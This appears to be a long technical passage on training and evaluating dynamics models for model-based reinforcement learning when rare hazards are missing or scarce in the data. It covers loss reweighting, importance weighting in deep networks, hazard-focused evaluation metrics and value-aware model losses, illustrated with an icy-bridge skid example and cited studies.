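Weighting a type of transition has no effect if the training data contains no examples of it, because a weight only multiplies terms already in the loss. If the vehicle's buffer contains no skids, a weight of 50 or 5,000 on skids does not change the fitted model.

### Hazards missing from the data

If a hazard has probability $r$ on each independent trial, the probability that it never occurs in $N$ trials is $(1-r)^N$. For the icy bridge, this gives the 37% chance of no skid in 1,000 crossings, and it takes about 3,000 crossings to reduce that chance to 5%. A buffer of 1,000 crossings without a skid is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true skid rate up to 0.3%. That is above the 0.2% break-even rate for the lower skid penalty of 500 units, so the buffer cannot justify crossing even under that penalty. An unrestricted model fitted to this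 buffer still gives skids a probability of zero, so the planner crosses.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures what happens when a planner relies on a model with such a gap. Each model is a program that a large language model writes from 40 recorded episodes of random actions and a description of the ordinary physics. The program predicts the next state, and the pipeline accepts it if it reproduces every recorded transition. In one of the three test worlds, a cart runs on a track with a small reward on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a wall that stops the cart. With the wall in its main test position, the cart hits it in 1.14% of random-action episodes, so the formula gives a 63% chance that 40 episodes contain no contact. Of 40 independent sets of 40 episodes, 20 contained none.

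The language models wrote 20 programs without a wall from those 20 samples, and all 20 passed the check. The planner then drove the cart into the wall and kept it there until the episode ended, because it chose the same route again at every step. With a hand-written model that omitted the wall, the planner earned a return of 0.02, compared with 17.77 with the true dynamics. The planner got stuck in the same way on a pendulum with a hard stop and a plane with two sticky patches. A second planner, which searches by the cross-entropy method, lost almost no return because its simulated plans seldom reached the boundary. The loss in return therefore depends on how far the planner searches as well as on the model.

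If no recorded transition touches the wall, two models that differ only at the wall make identical predictions on every recorded input, so a weighted loss is the same for both, whatever the weights. Aguilar Martín says that no reweighting recovers the rule. The rule has to come from another source, such as a description of the system. All 40 programs written from a description that mentioned the wall were exact. A learner's own assumptions can also supply the rule, but not reliably. Five programs for the pendulum contained a second stop that does not exist, and their samples could not expose the error.

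These are small, deterministic simulators that one researcher built around the effect, so they don't show how often real systems have such gaps. A test on weather forecasting comes closer. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet on records from 1979 to 2015. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. The researchers trained one version on all the data and another on only the samples with no Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone anywhere in the world. They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

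All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without major cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, even though its training data still included weaker storms. This suggests that upweighting the nearest available examples may not help when the critical ones are missing, although the experiment removed data and did not test weights. Versions trained without the major storms of only one ocean basin kept some skill on Category 5 storms there, so examples from one place can partly replace missing ones elsewhere. An engineer with no skid data from the bridge might therefore do better with skids from another bridge than with near-skids from this one.

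Newer weather models trained on data that includes storms have not shown a general weakness on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 cyclones. The two it classes as operational improved on a leading physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than over the whole globe. This does not contradict the removal experiment, which withheld storms from training.

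When no real example of an event exists, researchers can sometimes simulate one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) adjusted the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona by gradient descent through a differentiable weather model until the storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as synthetic training data, among other uses. A network trained on them can learn only what the weather model that generated them already gets right, and the synthetic storms give no information about how often such storms occur.

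### Ten skids in 10,000 crossings

If the buffer contains ten skids, weighting them can change the fitted model but adds no information about the true skid rate. An exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. A weight of 50 shifts the interval to between 2.3% and 8.4%, and dividing the odds by 50 restores the original interval.

The interval's width does not affect the planner's choice when the penalty for a skid is 500 or 5,000 units. For any penalty between about 550 and 2,100 units, however, the break-even rate falls inside the interval, and ten skids are too few to determine whether the vehicle should cross. Forty skids from 40,000 crossings would narrow the interval to roughly 0.07% to 0.14%.

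A small sample of skids may also omit the worst outcome. If one skid in ten takes the vehicle through the railing, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten recorded skids did. Giving those ten mild skids more weight then only makes the model more confident that skids are mild.

Meanwhile the weight makes other estimates noisier, as the weight on icy stops did for the brake delay. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

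$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average with the same precision, assuming that the quantity being averaged varies as much in skids as in ordinary crossings. With ten skids at weight 50 and 9,990 other crossings at weight 1, the weights sum to 10,490 and their squares to 34,990, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3,100. The table shows how quickly it falls. The last column is for a quantity that, like that delay, is the same in every crossing.

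| Weight on each skid | Fitted skid probability | Effective number of crossings | Standard error, relative to no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9,260 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 3,140 | 1.8 |
| 999 | 50% | 40 | 16 |

For anything that only skids can reveal, the number of relevant examples is ten in every row.

Whether ten is enough depends on what the model already assumes. In Aguilar Martín's cart world, a learner that was given the ordinary physics and had only to find the position of a wall recovered it exactly from four contacts among 3,200 transitions, and three were enough. A linear model fitted to the same transitions had an error at the wall of 4.17, compared with 4.18 without any contacts, while its largest error elsewhere rose from about $10^{-14}$ to 0.012. Weighting the contacts more heavily would distort the linear fit further, but it still could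 not represent a wall. The language models did not recover the rule for a two-dimensional sticky patch in any of 156 attempts with contacts in the sample, although a simple least-squares fit found the circle on 12 of 20 samples.

### Networks that fit every example

So far the model has had to trade off errors on some transitions against errors on others, either because outcomes are random or because its capacity is limited. A large network that can fit every training example may not face this tradeoff, so weighting some errors more heavily need not change the model that training produces.

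In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to classify 10,000 small images as cats or dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to that number. Across the 17 weightings, with a majority vote over nine random initializations for each, the models agreed on 82% of test images. Single runs that differed only in initialization agreed on 78%, so even an extreme weight changed the final labels about as little as a new random seed did, though the figures are not quite comparable because the vote removes some noise.

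The effect of the weights took a long time to fade. The language model BERT usually needs three or four passes of further training on a new task, but when Byrd and Lipton trained it to recognize paraphrases, the more extreme weights still affected it for more than 100 passes. In the image experiments, the networks classified the training data perfectly long before the effect began to fade.

The explanation comes from theory on linear classifiers. When a classifier can separate the training data, it can always lower the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its scores, so the scale $c$ keeps growing. Let $m$ be an example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary. Once $c$ is large, the loss on a correctly classified example is close to $e^{-cm}$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

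$$w\,e^{-cm} = e^{-c\left(m - \frac{\log w}{c}\right)}$$

Giving an example weight $w$ therefore has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $(\log w)/c$. For a weight of 50, that shift is about 1 when $c$ is 4 and about 0.01 when $c$ is 400. In the limit, the classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Soudry and colleagues proved this limit for linear models in 2017, and Xu, Ye and Ruan worked out the weighted case in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). According to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), they found that weights on common losses do not change the model that training converges to, though they can speed up convergence on imbalanced data.

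The formula suggests remedies that keep $c$ small. One is to stop training early. In Byrd and Lipton's ten-class experiment, weighting helped early in training, but the benefit then wore off. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies this in a simplified model that treats the network's internal features as free variables. Penalizing large parameters with an L2 term also limits $c$. This restored part of the effect of weighting in Byrd and Lipton's networks, but dropout, which randomly silences units and does not limit the scale, restored none. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same overall conclusion that the effect of weights fades. Byrd and Lipton object to such remedies because the strength of the penalty then determines how much a weight counts, and there is no principled way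 to choose that strength.

A different loss avoids the problem. If the loss falls as $1/(cm)$ instead of exponentially, a weight of 50 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 50, at any scale. Another option is to multiply each class's score by its own factor inside the loss. The effect of this factor grows with $c$, while that of an added offset such as $\log 50$ fades. *Thumb on the Scale* credits the vector-scaling loss, which uses such factors, with overcoming the ineffectiveness of weights in very large models. The paper itself studies retraining only a network's last layer, a model small enough that weights still have an effect.

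### From classifiers to dynamics models

Byrd and Lipton list off-policy reinforcement learning, which learns from data gathered by another policy, among the fields where their findings raise concern, but they tested only classifiers. For a dynamics model, the effect of weighting depends largely on whether the model can distinguish the recorded transitions from one another.

If the model receives only a position and a speed, thousands of crossings have the same inputs and a few end in a skid. No network can fit all of them, so the loss has a finite minimum, and an outcome weight of 50 multiplies the fitted odds by 50 however long training lasts. If a world model receives camera images, every crossing has slightly different pixels, so a large enough network can memorize the ten that ended in a skid, even if the skids were pure chance. In a similar test, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training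 labels at random. The network still separated the noisy sample, and the weights still had little effect.

The repair described earlier, dividing the fitted odds by the training weight, is risky when the weight has had little effect. Suppose a long training run has removed the effect of a weight of 50, and the model reports the true skid rate of 0.1%. Dividing the odds by 50 lowers this to 0.002%. If a skid costs 5,000, the break-even rate is 0.02%, so the planner crosses when it should not. Correcting the odds on held-out crossings is safer than assuming that the weight had its full effect.

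Many dynamics models predict numbers with squared error instead of classifying, and it is simpler to explain why the effect of weighting fades in that setting, at least for linear models. When a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained by gradient descent from zero, every update adds a combination of the training inputs to its parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. Training with any positive weights leads to that same model, and the weights change only the path and speed. Real networks are not linear, and models in reinforcement learning rarely train to this limit because new transitions keep arriving in the buffer. The weights may keep some influence for that reason alone.

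An engineer can check whether a larger weight could help by comparing the model's error on the training skids with its error on held-out skids. If the model predicts the training skids almost perfectly but the held-out skids badly, the training loss on skids can't fall much further, and a larger weight will not help. If the error on the training skids is high, a larger weight could reduce it.

Byrd and Lipton did find one intervention with a lasting effect. Discarding examples of one class shifted the network's predictions towards the other, and weights meant to compensate did not undo the shift. The largest-margin boundary depends on where the data lie, and removing examples changes that. In the bridge example, however, removing examples would mean discarding safe crossings, which distorts the skid rate just as an outcome weight does.

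### Changing the data instead

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) make the strongest recent case for improving the training data. They define hallucination as predicted video that looks plausible but departs from the true dynamics, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. They attribute it mainly to thin coverage, meaning too few examples from some regions of states and actions. To test this, they trained a 350-million-parameter world model on about 20 million frames from 200 simulated control tasks.

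The 20 largest tasks held 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest held 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling each task, rather than each frame, equally often. On held-out recordings from the same tasks, predicted videos improved by 0.88 decibels over the base model, and the model responded more strongly to its action input. They also tried weighting the loss and report that changing the sampling worked better, but give no figures. One possible reason is that weighting makes training steps noisier. At a weight of 50, nine in ten batches of 100 crossings contain no skid, and in most of the others a single skid accounts for a third of the batch's total weight. Drawing skids 50 times as often has the same effect on average but puts a few in almost every batch.

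Sampling evenly did not help the model predict videos of ten tasks it had never seen. Hansen and Wang collected 50 new recordings per task in several ways and trained the model further on each set. The table gives the quality of the predicted video relative to repeating the last frame, and the score of a planner that used the model. Random actions without a model scored 0.118.

| New recordings from the unseen tasks | Video quality (decibels) | Planning score |
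|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Zero actions | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Sequences where the model looked least reliable | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

New data fixed the video in every case, but the planner did worse with recordings of zero or random actions than with no new data. What the recordings covered mattered more than whether they were new. The scores come from three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but the pattern fits the objective mismatch described earlier.

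In the same study, the number of training frames for a task barely predicted whether the model would hallucinate on it. Frame count scored 0.53 at detecting videos worse than a frozen frame, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The warning signals Hansen and Wang computed from the model's internal behavior scored 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion in the scene scored 0.93 without using any information about coverage. Their conclusion that hallucination is inherently a coverage problem goes further than this evidence. All the tasks are simulated, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings hold for larger models or real robots.

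Coverage in their sense concerns states and actions, so it suits the cart's wall better than the skid. Random driving seldom reaches the wall, but a system that seeks out unfamiliar places would find it. Aguilar Martín's planner found it by accident, and on both the cart and the pendulum, one contact was enough to mark the boundary and stop the planner from running into it again. For a vehicle, that first contact could be a crash. A search for new states will not single out the skid on the icy bridge, because the vehicle has already crossed the bridge 10,000 times and only the outcome is rare.

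Modeling skids therefore takes two kinds of data. Staged skids on a closed, slippery track show how the vehicle moves once it starts to slide, and a few hundred runs could supply more examples than years of deliveries. Developers can also search for cases that a model gets wrong, or add accident videos to driving data. Only ordinary crossings, or a trusted estimate of the grip there, can show how often the vehicle skids on the bridge. At one skid per thousand crossings, collecting thirty more skids takes about 30,000 crossings.

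## How accuracy on rare hazards is measured

A model's average error barely depends on how well it predicts rare hazards. Suppose hazards make up 0.1% of transitions, and the model's error is 10 on hazards and 1 on everything else. The average is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.009. Halving the error on hazards lowers the average to 1.004, a drop of about 0.5%. Reducing the error on ordinary transitions alone by 0.5% lowers it by about the same amount. Hazards would account for half the average only if their error were 999 times the ordinary error.

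When a world model predicts images, hazards are diluted by their small size within a frame as well as by their rarity across frames. A pedestrian who fills 1% of the frame in 0.1% of frames accounts for one pixel in 100,000.

### Alarms, probabilities and decisions

The simplest alternative is to average the error over hazard transitions alone. Even a perfect model can have a large error on this measure, depending on its input. On the icy bridge, a perfect model that receives only position and speed gives every crossing a 0.1% chance of a skid. Its error on the recorded skids is therefore large, and no training weight can reduce it without worsening the predictions for safe crossings.

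Other measures treat the model as an alarm that goes off when the predicted hazard probability passes a threshold. Hazard recall is the share of real hazards that set it off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real. Take 100,000 transitions with 100 hazards, a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The alarm goes off for 90 hazards and for 999 of the 99,900 harmless transitions, so its precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%. Perfect recall would raise that only to 9%. Fewer false alarms make a much larger difference:

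| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 transitions | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

Precision also depends on the share of hazards in the test set. If half the test cases are hazards, an alarm with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate has a precision of 99%.

Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose the delivery vehicle's model also receives a camera image, and the vehicle goes round whenever this alarm sounds. The skid risk on approaches without an alarm is 10 in 98,911, or 0.01%, which is low enough to justify crossing even when the penalty for a skid is 5,000 units. With a penalty of 500, the vehicle earns about 0.94 units per approach, compared with 0.5 for always crossing. With a penalty of 5,000, it earns about 0.49, compared with 0 for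 always going round. The alarm is well worth using, although eleven out of twelve alarms are false, because each false alarm only causes a detour. If the same alarm triggered emergency braking on a motorway, the 999 needless stops could do more harm than the 90 detected hazards would have.

Recall alone is easy to inflate. An outcome weight of 50 raises every predicted hazard probability, so more hazards pass a fixed threshold even if the model is no better at predicting which crossings end in a skid. A fair comparison sets each model's threshold so that the false-alarm rates match. If the planner evaluates whole plans, those rates should also be measured per plan, because with a 1% false-alarm rate on each of 100 independent steps, 63% of harmless plans contain at least one false alarm.

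These measurements are imprecise when the test set contains few hazards. If a model catches nine of ten held-out hazards, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, and another model that catches seven may be just as good. Estimating a recall of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 hazards, or 140,000 transitions if one in 1,000 is a hazard.

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. It is usually summarized by expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If ten of 10,000 crossings end in a skid, a model that gives every crossing a zero probability of skidding has an error of only 0.001, which looks excellent. Comparing the sum of the predicted probabilities with the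 number of skids is more informative. For a model that predicts 4.8% for every crossing, the sum is 480, compared with ten actual skids. Calibration does not measure whether a model can tell dangerous crossings from safe ones, since a model that predicts 0.1% for every crossing is perfectly calibrated.

Regret measures the decision itself. It is the real return of the best policy minus the real return of the policy that someone chose with the model. A related quantity, the exploitability gap, is the return that the model predicts for the chosen policy minus the return it really earns. On the bridge the two can disagree:

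- If a skid costs 5,000 and the model puts its probability at 0.01%, the planner crosses and expects to gain 0.5 units. It really loses 4 on average. The regret is 4 and the gap is 4.5.
- If a skid costs 500 and the model puts its probability at 5%, the planner goes round, as it should not. The regret is 0.5, but the gap is zero, because the model is right about the detour.

The exploitability gap therefore detects missed hazards but may not detect excessive caution. Estimating either quantity by trial takes a lot of data. At the higher penalty, it would take about 6,200 real crossings, including six skids, for the loss of 4 units per crossing to be two standard errors from zero.

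### The forecaster's dilemma

Recall and the error on hazard transitions both use only the cases in which the hazard happened. Lerch and colleagues call the problem this creates the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. Their case study compares four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. An autoregression whose parameters drift over time gave the best growth forecasts over all quarters, but a plain autoregression with fixed parameters scored better on the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible.

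*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that selecting extreme events after they occur makes even a calibrated forecast appear to have underestimated them. The effect is strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the misleading ranking of forecasts disappeared once the forecaster's information determined most of the outcome. The problem is therefore smaller for a hazard that is visible in advance, such as an icy road, than for a skid that depends mostly on chance.

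One remedy is to weight thresholds instead of outcomes. Let $F(z)$ be the predicted probability that a quantity, such as a stopping distance, will be at most $z$. For each $z$, take the squared gap between $F(z)$ and what happened, which is 1 if the outcome $y$ was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up these squared gaps over all $z$, and lower is better. The threshold-weighted version, from Gneiting and Ranjan, gives some values of $z$ more weight:

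$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

With $w(z) = 1$ above a danger threshold $t$ and 0 below it, the score evaluates only the predicted probabilities of dangerous values. The weight does not depend on the observed outcome, so every case enters the average, including the harmless ones, and no forecast can score better on average than the true distribution.

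The vehicle in this example stops in 10 m on a dry road and 40 m on ice, and an obstacle is 30 m ahead. 1% of its stops are on black ice that the model cannot recognize, and $t$ is 30 m. The table lists scores for four forecasts.

| Forecast | Score on a dry stop | Score on an icy stop | Average over all stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 m | 0 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 1% chance of 40 m (the truth) | 0.001 | 9.8 | 0.099 |
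| 50% chance of 40 m | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always 40 m | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |

On icy stops alone, the forecast that always predicts 40 m is perfect and the true forecast is nearly the worst. When all stops are scored, the order reverses, but the true forecast beats the one that ignores ice by only 1% because neither can tell which stops will be icy. A model that could recognize the ice would score a perfect 0. The score therefore mostly rewards recognizing icy stops and is a weak test of whether a model has the right base rate.

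The "extremist" forecast described earlier shows the same reversal. Its CRPS on the largest 5% of observations was 0.79, better than the perfect forecaster's 0.96, but its threshold-weighted score over all cases was 0.575, worse than the perfect forecaster's 0.018.

Many dynamics models only produce samples of the next state. For these there is an equivalent formula,

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}\,|v(X) - v(y)| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|v(X) - v(X')|$$

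where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the model and $v(z) = \max(z, t)$. In other words, raise every sampled or observed value below the threshold to the threshold and compute the ordinary score.

The score works only if the test set contains hazards. Lerch and colleagues point out that if no test case passes the threshold, the forecast with the smallest probability of danger gets the best score. If 1% of stops are on ice, a test of 100 stops has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model that gives ice zero probability would then rank first.

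A current dispute in weather forecasting depends on these choices. Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts only where a weather record was broken, and found that a leading physics-based model beat the models trained on past weather. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used the threshold-weighted score on all cases from 2020. For monthly records, the learned model GraphCast scored better than the physics-based one on every variable and at every lead time. Biegert, Allen and colleagues had first turned each single-value forecast into a distribution fitted to the observations, which removes systematic bias. Their scores therefore measure how much information the forecasts contain, and GraphCast's raw output may still miss a record.

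In a parallel study of record-breaking events from 2022, the same group found that the learned models predicted records less often than the physics-based model. Misses made up most of the learned models' error on extremes, while false alarms made up most of the physics-based model's error. The differences in ranking came mainly from poor calibration, which recalibration can often fix, and much less from failing to tell record days from ordinary ones.

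### Infrequent, badly predicted, costly

Papers on reweighting call the transitions they target "rare" or "hard", but these terms have at least three different meanings. The skid fits all three, which makes them easy to confuse.

An event can be rare, badly predicted or harmful without being the other two. If only one street on a vehicle's route has a painted logo on the tarmac, driving over it is rare, but the vehicle moves exactly as it does on plain tarmac. Very low wind speeds are also rare but seldom do harm, so Biegert and colleagues left them out of their evaluation of extremes. Leaves moving in the wind appear in a large share of camera frames, and no model can forecast their exact motion, but a wrong forecast does no harm. In cartpole, the pole falling ends the episode, but early in training this happens in almost every episode, and a model quickly learns that a steeply tilted pole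 will fall.

A method that emphasizes one kind of event may not help with another, so a test set should contain the kind of event the method is claimed to predict better. Test sets built from the cases an old model predicted worst exaggerate a new model's improvement. Part of the old model's error on those cases is due to chance in its training run, so retraining it with a different random seed would also appear to improve accuracy.

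### Judging a world model by its declared use

Regret depends on the decisions a model is used for, so the same model can have small regret in one use and large regret in another. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* therefore proposes that developers declare a "decision contract" before they report scores. The contract names the tasks, the type of policy, the available actions, the time horizon and the intended use, such as planning or comparing policies. Developers also list the outcomes that count, which can include contacts and safety conditions. For the delivery vehicle, they might list winter trips as the task, the bridge and the detour as the available actions, and skids and arrival times as the outcomes.

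The proposal then tests the model on four groups of policies: those that collected the data, fixed policies of varying strength, policies that lead away from the data, and policies optimized against the model itself. The optimized group is the most relevant to hazards because planners exploit a model's mistakes.

The paper argues against visual-quality scores because they measure whether a predicted video looks plausible or resembles a recorded one, not whether a different action would lead to a different result. A model could generate the same smooth grasp whatever the gripper command and still score well. The paper cites WorldArena, where ranking models by visual quality gave a different order from ranking them by usefulness, and RoboWM-Bench, where video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the task shown. Of the roughly forty works it surveys, about a dozen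 checked whether the model ranked policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. The paper accepts visual scores for debugging, and as the main measure for models whose purpose is to generate video.

Newer evidence is more favorable to visual scores. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chained 324,000 generated video segments into long robot episodes, and human judges scored each episode from 0 to 3 on whether it ended in success or failure as the real one had. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these scores. Some of that correlation arises because the scale also gives an extra point for visual quality. Two measures of visual stability had negative correlations, −0.45 for backgrounds and −0.42 for textures, because a frozen video is perfectly stable but ignores every action.

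Neither scheme is suitable for hazards without changes. The scale that Ma and colleagues use treats a failure predicted as a success the same as a success predicted as a failure, but for a skid the two mistakes have very different consequences. As an example for tabletop robots, the position paper suggests passing models with an expected calibration error of at most 0.15. A model that never predicts a skid would easily meet that threshold. The paper does say that thresholds should vary by domain and that safety-critical uses need worst-case tests and counts of safety violations.

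### Reading an experiment

A reader can check five things before believing that a reweighting method improves predictions of hazards:

- The experiment reports a measure on hazards alone, and the paper says how it defined a hazard and how many the test set contained.
- False alarms appear next to recall, both at the same threshold and at the natural base rate. Without them, a model that always predicts the hazard would win.
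- Overall accuracy comes from the original, unweighted mix of transitions, so that any loss on ordinary ones is visible.
- The baseline had the same data, model size, training time and tuning effort. Otherwise the gain may come from the extra compute, or from new simulated hazards that the baseline never received.
- Several random seeds support the result, and the paper gives the spread. Success in the three PushT runs described earlier varied by 14 points, so a gain of five points from a single run of each method could easily be chance.

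## Weights taken from the value function or the policy

An engineer who knows how a planner will use a model can derive the training weights from the task, so that each error counts in proportion to how much it harms decisions. The weights can come from a good trajectory, the policy, or the value function, which estimates the future reward from each state under a policy.

The experiments on these methods include no hazard like the skid, so the bridge figures below are calculated from the formulas rather than measured. They assume that the state after a safe crossing has a value of 100 units and that a skid ends in a ditch 5 m to the side, where the value is 0.

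### Distance from a good trajectory

Lambert and colleagues followed their study of objective mismatch with a simple remedy. For each recorded pair $y$ of state and action, they measured the distance $d^*(y)$ to the nearest point on an expert trajectory and multiplied the model's loss by

$$\omega(y) = c\,e^{-d^*(y)}$$

The weight is 1 on the expert trajectory and falls towards 0 at the edge of the state–action space. The cartpole test started with 25 million transitions sampled uniformly over that space. Each training set contained 10 to 2,500 of these transitions, chosen from within a set distance of a 200-point expert trajectory, and this distance varied between sets.

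Averaged over 100 trials, weighting gave higher reward with small training sets but more variable results with large ones. Models trained only on points very close to the optimal trajectory did worse, because the planner chooses actions partly at random and reaches states those models were not trained on. Lambert and colleagues call the method impractical when the optimal trajectory is unknown. They suggest estimating the trajectory and the weights together during training, but did not try it.

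Because $\omega$ depends only on the state and action, it is an input weight and is the same for skids and safe crossings. It can do harm when the model's capacity is limited. If the ditch has a value of −4,900, so that a skid lowers the return by 5,000 units, the best route is the detour and every bridge crossing lies far from it. The planner needs a good prediction of the bridge to reject it, but at a distance of 5 the weight is $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, so the ten recorded skids together count for less than a tenth of one transition on the detour.

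Weights based on the current policy's visits have the same weakness. They correct for covariate shift, taking the policy's visits as the inputs the model will receive in use. They direct the model's capacity to where the vehicle now goes, which is sensible when old data come from a policy the vehicle no longer uses. But once the planner stops crossing the bridge, the weight on crossings falls to zero. A model of limited capacity may then stop predicting the skid, and the planner may start crossing again.

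### Penalizing the error in value

Value-aware model learning (VAML) changes the loss itself. In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski call fitting a full predictive model by log-loss "an overkill", because it ignores the decision problem that the model is meant to serve. Their loss compares the average value of the next state under the true dynamics $M$ with its average value under the model:

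$$\mathcal{L}_V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\left(\sum_{s'} M(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - \sum_{s'} p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\right)^2\right]$$

On the bridge, a model that assigns probability $q$ to a skid has a value error of $(q - 0.001)$ times the cost of a skid. The table shows the loss for the four models from the first bridge example.

| Skid probability in the model | Loss if the ditch is worth 0 | Loss if the ditch is worth −4,900 |
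|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the true rate) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.008 | 20 |
| 5% | 24 | 60,000 |
| exactly 0 | 0.01 | 25 |

The loss grows with the square of the difference in value, so failing to predict a skid adds 2,500 times as much loss when the skid lowers the value by 50 times as much. A slightly better prediction of the vehicle's speed can no longer offset that loss, unless speed also changes the value.

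Likelihood training also limits the value error, but only loosely. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, gives the standard bound: the value error is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ times the value function's largest absolute value. For the model with a skid probability of 0.01% and a ditch worth −4,900, the bound is about 260 units and the true error is 4.5. In Farahmand's more extreme example, the value function is constant, so the value-aware loss is zero for every model, however wrong its predictions. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based* (2021) notes that likelihood, unlike VAML, penalizes a prediction that swaps one next state for another of equal value.

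The value function is unknown while the model is still learning, so Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski took the worst case over a class of possible value functions. Finding it is manageable when the class is linear but hard when the class is all the functions a neural network can represent.

*Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) showed that if the class contains every function that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between states, the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is probability moved times distance moved. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as the reason to train world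 models with Wasserstein losses.

On the bridge, a model that omits the skid misplaces a thousandth of the probability by 5 m, so its Wasserstein distance from the truth is 0.005 m. This distance is the same whether the ditch is worth 0 or −4,900, so training on it alone accounts for how far away the ditch is but not how bad it is. Accounting for the ditch's value requires multiplying the distance by the steepest slope of the value function, which is 20 units per metre when the ditch is worth 0 and 1,000 when it is worth −4,900.

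Farahmand's iterative version, IterVAML, replaces the worst case with the current estimate of the value function, $V_k$. The agent collects transitions and fits the model by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_k(s'_i) - \sum_{s'} p_\theta(s' \mid s_i,a_i)\,V_k(s')\right)^2$$

It then updates the value function once using the fitted model, and repeats. This follows value iteration, the standard algorithm that computes each estimate of the value function from the previous one. Each update needs only the average of $V_k$ over next states, so a model that gets that average right can replace the real environment for that step.

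Farahmand proved a bound on the squared value error. In addition to the lowest error the model class can achieve, the bound includes a term that shrinks with more data and grows with the square of the value function's largest magnitude. Changing the ditch's value from 0 to −4,900 multiplies that term by about 2,400, so a severe hazard loosens this bound, as it does the bound in the simulation lemma.

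### Scaling errors by the value gradient

In *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons why IterVAML did not beat likelihood training in practice, despite its theoretical motivation. First, the loss evaluates the value function at the model's predicted states, which may lie far outside the data, where the value network's output is meaningless. Second, any state with the right value minimizes the loss, so the model can learn to predict a remote state and stay stuck there after the value function changes.

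In an experiment on a simulated pendulum with a small neural network as the model, the IterVAML loss fell quickly for the first value function but diverged when the value function changed. The network had learned to predict states that the pendulum cannot reach. A linear model remained stable under the same loss.

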